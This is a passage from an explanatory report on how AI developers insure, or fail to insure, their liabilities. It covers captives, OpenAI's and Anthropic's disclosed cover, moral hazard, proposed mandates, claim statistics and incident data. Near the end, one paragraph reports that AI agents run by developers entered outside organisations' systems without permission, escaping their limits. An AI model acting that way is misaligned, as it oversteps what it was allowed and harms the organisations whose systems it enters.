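Directors insured through a captive can be in a similar position. Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, has expressly let companies insure their directors this way since 2022. Directors need this cover most when the company is bankrupt and can't pay their legal bills, which is also when the captive can't get more money from its parent.

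### OpenAI's disputed $300 million

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investor funds, meaning cash they had already raised by selling shares, to settle lawsuits.

The newspaper reported that Aon had helped OpenAI obtain up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Bipasha Dey's summary for Reuters. People familiar with the policy gave that figure, but another person said the amount was significantly lower. All of them agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and the companies and Aon didn't immediately comment. Aon is a broker, so other companies would carry the risk.

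Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised a total of $60 billion by then, so even the disputed $300 million in coverage was 0.5% of that. If OpenAI had faced a $1.5 billion settlement like Anthropic's and its insurers had paid the full $300 million, it would still have owed $1.2 billion.

Dey reports that OpenAI had considered self-insurance by setting aside investors' money, and had discussed a captive. The newspaper's account is evidence that OpenAI was looking for alternatives to ordinary insurance, but not that it had formed or funded a captive or bought reinsurance through one.

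Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for model providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. A captive could help OpenAI reach more reinsurers, but those reinsurers would share his worry about correlated losses accumulating.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic paid at least part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself. In 2025, a person with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the company was partly using its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported from the company's filing that insurance hadn't fully paid for the settlement. Together these accounts suggest that insurers paid some of it, but neither gives the split.

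The filing was Anthropic's S-1, which it published on October 26, 2026. An S-1 is the document a US company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks.

Anthropic told investors that insurers might lack the "expertise" as well as the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's warning that it might not get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". The warning covers both a refusal to sell and too high a price, without identifying which is the main obstacle. Anthropic also said in its summary of risks that its "contractual protections and insurance" might be insufficient, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

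Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in an S-1, since shareholders may sue over one they leave out. Anthropic's warnings therefore don't show that it expects such a loss. The warnings might even make insurance claims harder to win. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's concession that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", and an insurer might argue that Anthropic knew about the problem when it bought the policy.

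Sellers also reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses. AI companies commonly indemnify business customers, for example against a publisher's lawsuit over text that the model wrote. If Anthropic's uncapped indemnities include promises of this kind, a single fault could trigger many of them, and Anthropic would owe the total even after its insurance ran out. Such promises move losses from customers to the developer, unlike the liability waivers that Jia and colleagues describe, which leave losses with deployers.

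Anthropic has far more money than the invented developer. It held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to S-1 figures quoted by the blog thezvi. The copyright settlement equals about 1% of that $131.7 billion total, and a $5 billion loss would be about 4%. A $50 billion loss, around the level that Trout and colleagues consider almost uninsurable, would be about 38%.

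Anthropic raised more in November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the company expected about $104.8 billion after fees from the public offering and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies.

But Anthropic has promised much of its future money to suppliers. In an amended S-1 on November 2, it reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). It estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts. These payments fall due over many years, the last in 2045, so they don't cancel out the cash, but a disaster that stopped Anthropic's sales could leave it short of money even if the direct damage was modest. thezvi also reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so a fronting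 insurer might want extra security.

A company this rich gains little safety from moving $100 million into a captive. It might still want one to buy reinsurance or to show customers a policy.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It announced in June 2026 that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially, and Sam Altman later ruled out a share sale that year (Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026)). The filing was still confidential when International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share* appeared in November. If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Until then, the disputed figure from 2025 is the best public information about its cover.

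### Do developers that keep their losses take more care?

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a strong incentive to avoid causing it. Insurance weakens that incentive, a problem known as moral hazard. On this view, the lack of cover for developers could be good for safety, and a pure captive doesn't weaken the incentive because the developer is still spending its own money.

If an AI developer goes bankrupt, its shareholders may lose the value of their shares, but limited liability prevents victims from taking the shareholders' personal assets. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it might cause "judgment-proof".

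The cap is much higher for Anthropic, whose offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A disaster could destroy all of that value, so its owners have a lot to lose from accidents whose damages far exceed its cash holdings. But victims couldn't collect the $1.5 trillion, because most of it reflects expected future profits, which may disappear with the accident. A $300 billion disaster could cost shareholders everything and still leave most of the victims' losses unpaid. So for the richest developers, limited liability may justify mandatory insurance more as a way to compensate victims than as a way to encourage care.

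Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists reasons besides limited liability why a developer may take too little care, even when it can afford the damages. Developers are racing one another for customers. Safety research costs money up front and also benefits rivals. A government might rescue a company in trouble, and founders may be too optimistic.

An outside insurer could help most when a developer is too optimistic about its risks. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected losses by $5 million a year, so it is worth taking. A developer that thinks both chances are a tenth as large would expect it to save only $500,000 a year and would see no financial reason to take it.

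| Who covers the $500 million, and how | Yearly saving as the developer sees it | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic developer, from its own funds | $5 million | Yes |
| An optimistic developer, from its own funds | $0.5 million | No |
| The optimistic developer's captive, using its owner's estimate | $0.5 million | No |
| An outside insurer that checks the precaution and gives a full discount | $5 million | Yes |
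| An outside insurer that doesn't check | nothing | No |

The captive does not correct the developer's mistake. Reinsurance might correct some of it, because a reinsurer that pays $400 million of the loss has a reason to inspect the developer too. The last row is the worst case, because an outside insurer that charges the same price whatever the developer does removes even the small reason the optimistic developer had to be careful.

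### Should the law bar pure captives?

Trout's proposed insurance mandate excludes pure captives because a company that owned one could otherwise meet the requirement by insuring itself. He wants the mandate to have a "net regulatory effect," meaning that insurers prevent more harm than they cause by making customers less careful. Insurers can do this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, pricing each customer separately, monitoring customers, and refusing to cover those that won't follow safe practices. A captive could in principle do the same, but it would have to impose these measures on its owner.

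Trout would also keep the mandate narrow. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* he argues that insurers can do the most good for catastrophic accidents that harm people who never dealt with the developer, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with its model. These people can't punish the developer by leaving, as customers can if its chatbot invents refunds. He thinks a mandate covering many small risks, with low limits and captives permitted, would be worse.

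In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz question whether insurers would do the work of regulating, and Schwarcz and Wolff later extended these doubts to AI. Besides the box-ticking mentioned earlier, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, or underpriced risks to gain market share.

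Some of these failures come from competition between insurers, most of which Trout's plan would remove. He prefers one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few developers. It wouldn't need to cut prices to win customers, and no rival could copy its safety research for free. But a single insurer might become slow or too friendly with its customers, and developers that disagreed with its judgement would have no other insurer to switch to.

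The plan does less to address the shortage of knowledge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge their worst risks, and developers can pay them more than most insurers can. Even good testers can't put a probability on a disaster they have never observed, as the testing section showed. An insurer that misjudges the risk as badly as the developer does will offer the wrong discount.

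Premiums may also have little influence on developers. Under the $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% reduces the insurer's expected claims by at most $10 million a year. Anthropic earned that much about every two hours from January to September 2026, based on revenue figures in International Business Times, and a developer won't delay a model for a month to save that amount.

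The insurer would have much more power if developers couldn't legally release a model without cover, because it could then block a release by refusing cover, almost as a licensing authority could. But an insurer with five customers of equal size would lose a fifth of its income by dropping one, and a mutual would be dropping one of its owners. Its willingness to refuse would depend partly on whether the government was ready to back it against a developer worth $1.5 trillion.

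The doubters therefore have a strong argument against relying on insurers in place of safety rules, but a weaker one for letting captives satisfy a mandate. If outside insurers monitor badly, a captive isn't likely to be much stricter with its own parent. A pure captive with enough capital would at least keep some money safe for victims, but a law could do that more directly by requiring developers to put cash in a trust.

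A ban on pure captives would also need careful wording. If the law required only a policy from a licensed outside insurer, a developer could pay one to front for its captive and still bear the whole loss. The ban would also rule out the captive in the example above, even though unrelated reinsurers carry $400 million of its $500 million limit. A mandate could avoid both problems by setting the amount of loss that unrelated companies must bear, regardless of who issues the policy. But so little cover is on sale that a developer might be unable to comply at any price until someone set up the mutual.

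## Whether few claims mean low risk or unpriced exposure

Insurers quote frontier developers high prices and low limits, yet they have paid very little for AI losses so far. A developer could argue that these low payouts show the cover is overpriced. An insurer could answer that the losses have already happened, but the claims either haven't been filed yet or weren't recorded as AI claims.

### How low the record is

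Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026 that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' current claims. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the AI cases Allianz was tracking could cost the whole industry about $100 million. That is about 0.6% of the world's annual cyber insurance premiums, which Trout and colleagues put at about $16 billion.

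Counts of incidents, lawsuits and claims measure different things, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Stage | Public figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 453 in 2025, up from 179 in 2023 | Events in an MIT database, for AI of all kinds |
| Lawsuits | About 800 in 2025, up 140% in a year | Suits by US consumers |
| Insurance claims | One in five insurance professionals | Those whose customers had AI losses, claims or both |
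| Denied claims | No public count | – |
| Insured losses | About $100 million | What the cases known to Allianz could cost, including unsettled ones |

The incident counts are from IT-Online, and the lawsuit figures are from Trout and colleagues. Even the number of lawsuits depends heavily on who counts them. For their own analysis, Trout and colleagues searched a George Washington University database for suits over generative AI and found only 173 from 2023 to 2025.

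None of these figures separates developers from deployers, but the subjects of the lawsuits help distinguish them. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates reported incidents, while US lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property. By mid-2026, artists and media companies had filed well over 100 such suits against developers. The developers' record so far therefore largely concerns how they got their training data, as does their largest known payment, Anthropic's copyright settlement.

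If insurers pay for deployers' losses at all, they mostly do so under ordinary policies. Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance "immaterial". Hardly anyone has bought this dedicated insurance, so it would have produced few claims even if AI agents were very dangerous.

### The one-in-five survey

The survey figure in the table comes from the insurance broker Gallagher. One in five insurance professionals surveyed said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (May 2026).

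Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* says that a fifth of respondents had customers who "experienced economic losses and/or made insurance claims" because of AI-related risks. That figure would include a respondent whose customer lost money but never claimed, so it is not the share of insurers that received AI claims. Carrier Management, which covered the survey in February, adds that the question was about the past year.

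Gallagher's *Two-thirds of organizations invest in AI training as adoption accelerates* (2026) reports that the whole survey covered 1,250 organisations in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. Gallagher's article on AI liability doesn't give the number of respondents who worked in insurance, but its other percentages allow a rough estimate. Where there had been losses, just over half of respondents reported full cover, 44% partial cover and 3% none. If that 3% was at least one person, and Gallagher didn't weight the answers, then at least 29 people had seen losses. Since they made up 20% of the insurance professionals surveyed, the total was roughly 145 or more. With 145, the margin of error on the 20% would be six or seven percentage points either way.

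The figure could also be consistent with a very low risk. If each respondent has 100 customers, and each customer independently has a 0.22% chance of an AI loss in a year, about a fifth of respondents will see at least one loss that year.

Some of these losses were probably crimes in which the criminal used AI. Gallagher notes that in MIT's incident data, malicious actors caused the overwhelming majority of AI incidents with direct losses above $1 million. The loss from a faked video call that tricks an accountant is AI-related, but it doesn't show whether the victim's own AI agent is reliable.

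The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no market data on AI claims. Cueto's *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study* reports that it received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* reports that concern was moderate overall, though members expected exposure to grow. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. But "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and underwriters may have picked careful customers, so the two surveys conflict less than they seem to.

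### What a record without claims can prove

A quiet record does put a ceiling on the true rate of claims. If claims arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in E years of exposure is e^(−λE). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λE) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/E, or about 3/E.

The invented insurer from the pricing section covered five developers for three years without a claim. That is 15 developer-years, so the upper bound is 3/15, or 0.2 claims per developer per year. The two underwriters who disagreed fivefold started from 0.02 and 0.10, both well below that bound.

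| True rate for each developer | Chance of no claims in 15 developer-years |
|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | 5% |
| Once in 10 years | 22% |
| Once in 50 years | 74% |
| Once in 250 years | 94% |

If each developer had a disaster once every 50 years on average, an insurer would still have a 74% chance of seeing no claims in 15 developer-years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the insurer would need 150 developer-years without a claim, or 30 years with five developers.

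The bound is higher still if its assumptions fail. If the rate of claims doubles every year, older years count for less, as in the pricing section, and the 15 developer-years are equivalent to only 8.75. The bound then rises to 0.34 for the latest year's rate and 0.69 for next year's. If one event would hit all five developers together, the insurer has only three years of evidence about it, and the bound is one event a year.

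Counting each deployer separately gives insurers far more evidence, but only about accidents that occur independently. If 10,000 deployers go a year without a certain kind of claim, the upper bound on its rate is 0.03% per deployer per year. For a fault in a model they all use, the same record is only one year of evidence, and the upper bound is three faults a year.

The formula also assumes that the insurer would have heard about every event.

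### From a harm to a paid claim

Suppose deployers' AI agents cause 100 harms in a year. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| Step | Share that gets through | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the harm | 50% | 50 |
| They attribute it to AI | 40% | 20 |
| They make a legal claim | 30% | 6 |
| A policy covers the claim and the insurer pays | 50% | 3 |

People can miss a harm because a faulty agent often doesn't crash. Trout and colleagues point out that it may appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers. A customer who gets a slightly low insurance quote from an agent may never learn that it made a mistake.

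Even when a loss is obvious, it is hard to attribute it to AI. Paige Cheasley of Gallagher says it can be tricky to separate a loss that AI caused from a larger problem in which AI played some part. EconoFact gives the example of a malware victim who may be unable to prove that the attacker used AI to write the malware.

Many victims decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost, or settle privately. Businesses that suffer the loss themselves may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Of the claims that reach an insurer, some are smaller than the retention and others fall under an exclusion.

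Harms that nobody attributes to AI can still cost the insurer money. In the example, people notice 30 harms without realising that AI was involved. If they claim and get paid at the same rates as the others, the insurer pays another four or five claims and files them under professional mistakes or cybercrime. It has then paid seven or eight claims for AI losses but recorded only three of them as AI-related.

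Harms that drop out at other stages cost the insurer nothing. An insurer prices the claims it expects to pay, so if the share of harms passing each stage never changed, it could reasonably price AI cover as low risk, even though harms were more than ten times as common as payments. But better logs could double the share of harms that people trace to AI, and lawyers could double the share of those that lead to claims. Recorded AI payments would then rise from three to twelve, even if the agents caused no more harm.

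Large harms are much less likely to go unrecorded. Someone who loses $20 may not notice, but a family whose child has died will look for a cause, and so will a company that has lost $1 billion. Unrecorded harms are therefore probably smaller on average than recorded ones.

### Payments that lag behind use

Lawsuits take time and AI use is growing quickly, so the claims paid so far can understate the risk. Suppose 1% of the agents in use each year cause a claim, the number of agents doubles every year, and insurers pay each claim three years after the harm. The number of claims paid in a year would then equal 0.125% of the agents in use that year, one-eighth of the actual claim rate.

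| Year of use | Agents | Claims these agents cause | Year insurers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 10 | 2026 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 20 | 2027 |
| 2025 | 4,000 | 40 | 2028 |
| 2026 | 8,000 | 80 | 2029 |

In 2026 insurers pay 10 claims while covering 8,000 agents. Dividing claims by agents gives a rate of 0.125%, an eighth of the true rate of 1%. Faster adoption makes the error much larger. Business spending on frontier AI roughly quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If the number of agents quadrupled every year, the same calculation would understate the rate 64-fold.

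Insurers set aside reserves for reported claims they haven't settled and for harms that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. They normally estimate the unreported harms from how long claims from earlier years took to come in, but they have almost no earlier years of AI claims to use.

The lag applies mostly to liability claims. A business whose agent deletes its database will tell its insurer within days, so the lag doesn't explain a shortage of claims for such losses.

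### Reasons to think the risk is low

One explanation for the small number of claims is that most AI mistakes are cheap. A chatbot that invents a refund policy may cost the company a few hundred dollars, which is less than the retention on most business policies. Companies also limit what an agent can spend and have employees approve its larger decisions.

Silent cover may also be less dangerous than it sounds, because a premium can account for a loss even if the policy doesn't mention its cause. Suppose the premium for an accounting firm's professional liability policy reflects a 1% yearly chance that a mistake leads to a claim. If an AI tool starts doing half the work and makes costly mistakes as often as the accountants did, the price is still right. Jeff Kulikowski, an underwriter at Westfield Specialty, told Risk & Insurance that his company treats an AI error within a technology firm's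 paid service as a professional mistake. The insurer would undercharge only if AI made more mistakes or more expensive ones, or made them for many customers at once.

AI may prevent some losses. Allianz found that companies using AI to prevent and detect attacks had materially lower costs from data breaches and business interruptions. Better-run companies may be the first to buy such tools, so this comparison probably overstates how much the tools help.

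Developers' contracts also protect them, often by making customers responsible for what the model does. Many lawsuits against developers may also fail, because plaintiffs have to persuade a court that the model caused the harm and that the developer should have prevented it, and few cases have reached that point. Copyright suits over training data may lead to large payments, but a developer that has settled over one set of books doesn't owe the money again each time somebody uses the model.

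Those who warn most loudly about hidden losses often earn money when businesses buy more cover, as AIUC, Allianz and Gallagher do. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote new AI policies.

### Reasons to think insurers have not priced it

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent. The accounting example works only if the insurer knows what its customers use AI for, but according to an industry report cited by Trout and colleagues, many insurers don't know their exposure because they haven't asked.

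The pending lawsuits are also larger than the paid claims. Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110 million from Google over the false search summaries, more than Allianz's figure for all the cases it knows of. Trout and colleagues expect that the wrongful-death suits against chatbot developers could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Hindustan Times reports that insurers specialising in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers also sell the cover, and their estimates include suits that the developers may win.

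In one case that reached a verdict, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded more than $240 million. Driving software differs from a chatbot, but the verdict shows how much a jury may award when it blames software for a death. Section 230, a 1996 US law, largely shields websites from liability for what other people post, but Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less because their models help create the content.

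Shareholder suits are becoming more common too. Allianz counted 22 AI-related securities class actions in the US by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023. Many accuse companies of exaggerating their AI abilities. Directors' and officers' insurers may have to pay for these suits even if no model makes a mistake.

In 2026, agents run by AI developers themselves got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Intrusions like these can be expensive to investigate and repair even if the agent takes nothing. The victim may claim on its own cyber policy, and the developer's liability insurer may not hear of the loss until the victim or its insurer demands repayment. The incidents are weak evidence of how much a typical failure costs. But an underwriter who thought a developer's agent had almost no chance of escaping its limits should now raise that estimate,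 regardless of the claims record.

### An index of incidents and usage

If AI is getting safer, incidents should grow more slowly than usage. Trout and colleagues tried to measure frontier AI incidents relative to usage from 2023 to 2025, much as road safety researchers measure deaths per mile driven.

They built one index for incidents and another for usage. They divided each data series by its starting value, usually the 2023 figure, so that every series began at 1, and then averaged the results.

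- The incident index combines reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about harmful content and banned accounts.
- The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on models. Business spending counts twice, because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

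By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of usage were therefore 19.6% of their 2023 level, the fall of about 80% mentioned earlier.

The researchers then checked whether any one series was responsible for the result. Leaving out one series at a time gave ratios between 11.2% and 30.9%. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception left out both the public incident reports and the lawsuits. The remaining company disclosures had too little data for 2023, and the incident index jumped to about 146.

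These tests can't detect a problem that affects every series. Businesses rarely publicise their agents' failures, and the press may lose interest as such failures become routine. If the share of incidents recorded had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level, actual incidents would have grown as fast as usage. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the public database is getting worse but don't estimate by how much.

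Other biases work in the opposite direction. A developer that spends more on finding misuse will report more of it. The company figures also include harms that the developer prevented, for example by banning an account before its owner did any damage. The amount of text that models process overstates the growth in usage, because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation measures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so measures per message fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

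The index is some evidence that everyday misuse and errors are becoming rarer per use. It is much less informative about insured losses, because it counts a banned account and a death as one incident each.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Some of the evidence that would help is already in insurers' files.

| What to watch | If the risk is low | If exposure is unpriced |
|---|---|---|
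| Claims by year of use, compared at the same age | Steady or falling for each unit of usage | Higher for each newer year |
| Near misses | Become rarer for each unit of usage | Become more common or more serious |
| Reserves for past years | Insurers release money they didn't need | Insurers keep adding money |
| Price of the same high layer | Falls as insurers learn more | Rises, or the cover disappears |

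Grouping claims by year of use removes the eightfold error in the earlier example. Suppose agents used in 2024 had produced two claims per 1,000 after one year and five after two. An insurer should compare the 2025 agents with the first figure after one year and with the second after two. If the 2025 agents have produced four claims per 1,000 after one year, the rate has probably doubled, even though the 2024 total is still higher. People could also be reporting claims sooner, so the insurer should check how long claims take to arrive.

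Near misses are most useful for estimating developers' risk, because developers' big losses are so rare. Suppose five developers report six serious near misses in 15 developer-years. If engineers judge that each had a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimated rate is 6 × 0.05 / 15, or 0.02 catastrophes per developer-year, which is the first underwriter's figure. If they judge the chance to be 25%, the rate is 0.10, the second underwriter's figure. The estimates still differ fivefold, but the disagreement is now about how close particular incidents came to catastrophe, and engineers can examine the safeguards that stopped them.

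Developers may hesitate to report near misses. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested that if a safety issue were reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement, a directors' and officers' insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover. This would give executives a strong reason not to write anything down. An insurer that wanted the information could promise in the policy not to deny cover because of near-miss reports.

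Reserves and prices are harder to interpret. An insurer that adds $50 million to its professional liability reserves may be responding to AI, inflation or a run of bad luck, and its accounts won't show which unless it has labelled the AI claims. It could make a rough estimate by checking a random sample of 500 closed claims for AI involvement. If 20 involved AI, that would suggest that about 4% of all closed claims do, though some of those losses would have happened without it.

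The price of a high layer of coverage at any one time combines expected losses, uncertainty about them, and the cost of capital. Changes in that price are more informative, especially if insurers offer higher limits as it falls. But new capital from investors can also lower the price, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

### What a shared database would need

No single insurer has enough AI claims to answer these questions quickly. If ten insurers each see 10 claims a quarter, each can estimate its claims rate with a typical error of about 32%. Pooling their data reduces the error to 10% before the technology has changed much.

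Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public reports with insurers' own data. It would include near misses as well as losses. For each event it would record:

- a short description, the kind of harm, who caused and who suffered it, and the estimated loss
- the type of system, the underlying model and the product version, and whether the system was already in use
- the cause, if anyone has found it, with evidence such as records of what the agent did
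- when and where it happened, the sources and an identification number

The model version would help insurers see that claims from a bank in Ohio and a shop in Texas had the same cause. The identification number would keep insurers from counting one event more than once when it led to claims on several policies.

Their list is preliminary, and a database for setting prices would need more. It should record how much all customers use AI, including those who had no losses, because 50 claims from a million agents is a far lower rate than 50 claims from a thousand. It should also record when the customer reported each claim, how much the insurer reserved and paid, and why it refused any part. Insurers could then measure some of the pass rates that were invented for the earlier example.

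Insurers may not want to share data, because an insurer with better data can pick the lower-risk customers. Cyber insurers competed this way for years before several large ones set up a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose by sharing, since AI data go out of date within months. They also argue that much of the information is less sensitive than cyber data, because a hacker can't learn how to break in from an error rate.

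Governments could require companies to disclose severe incidents, and could run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system for less severe ones. NASA runs one for aviation, where crews can report mistakes that didn't cause a crash. Anonymity would be harder to provide for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the model's name would identify the developer. Leaving out the name would protect the developer, but insurers then couldn't find other policies exposed to the same model.
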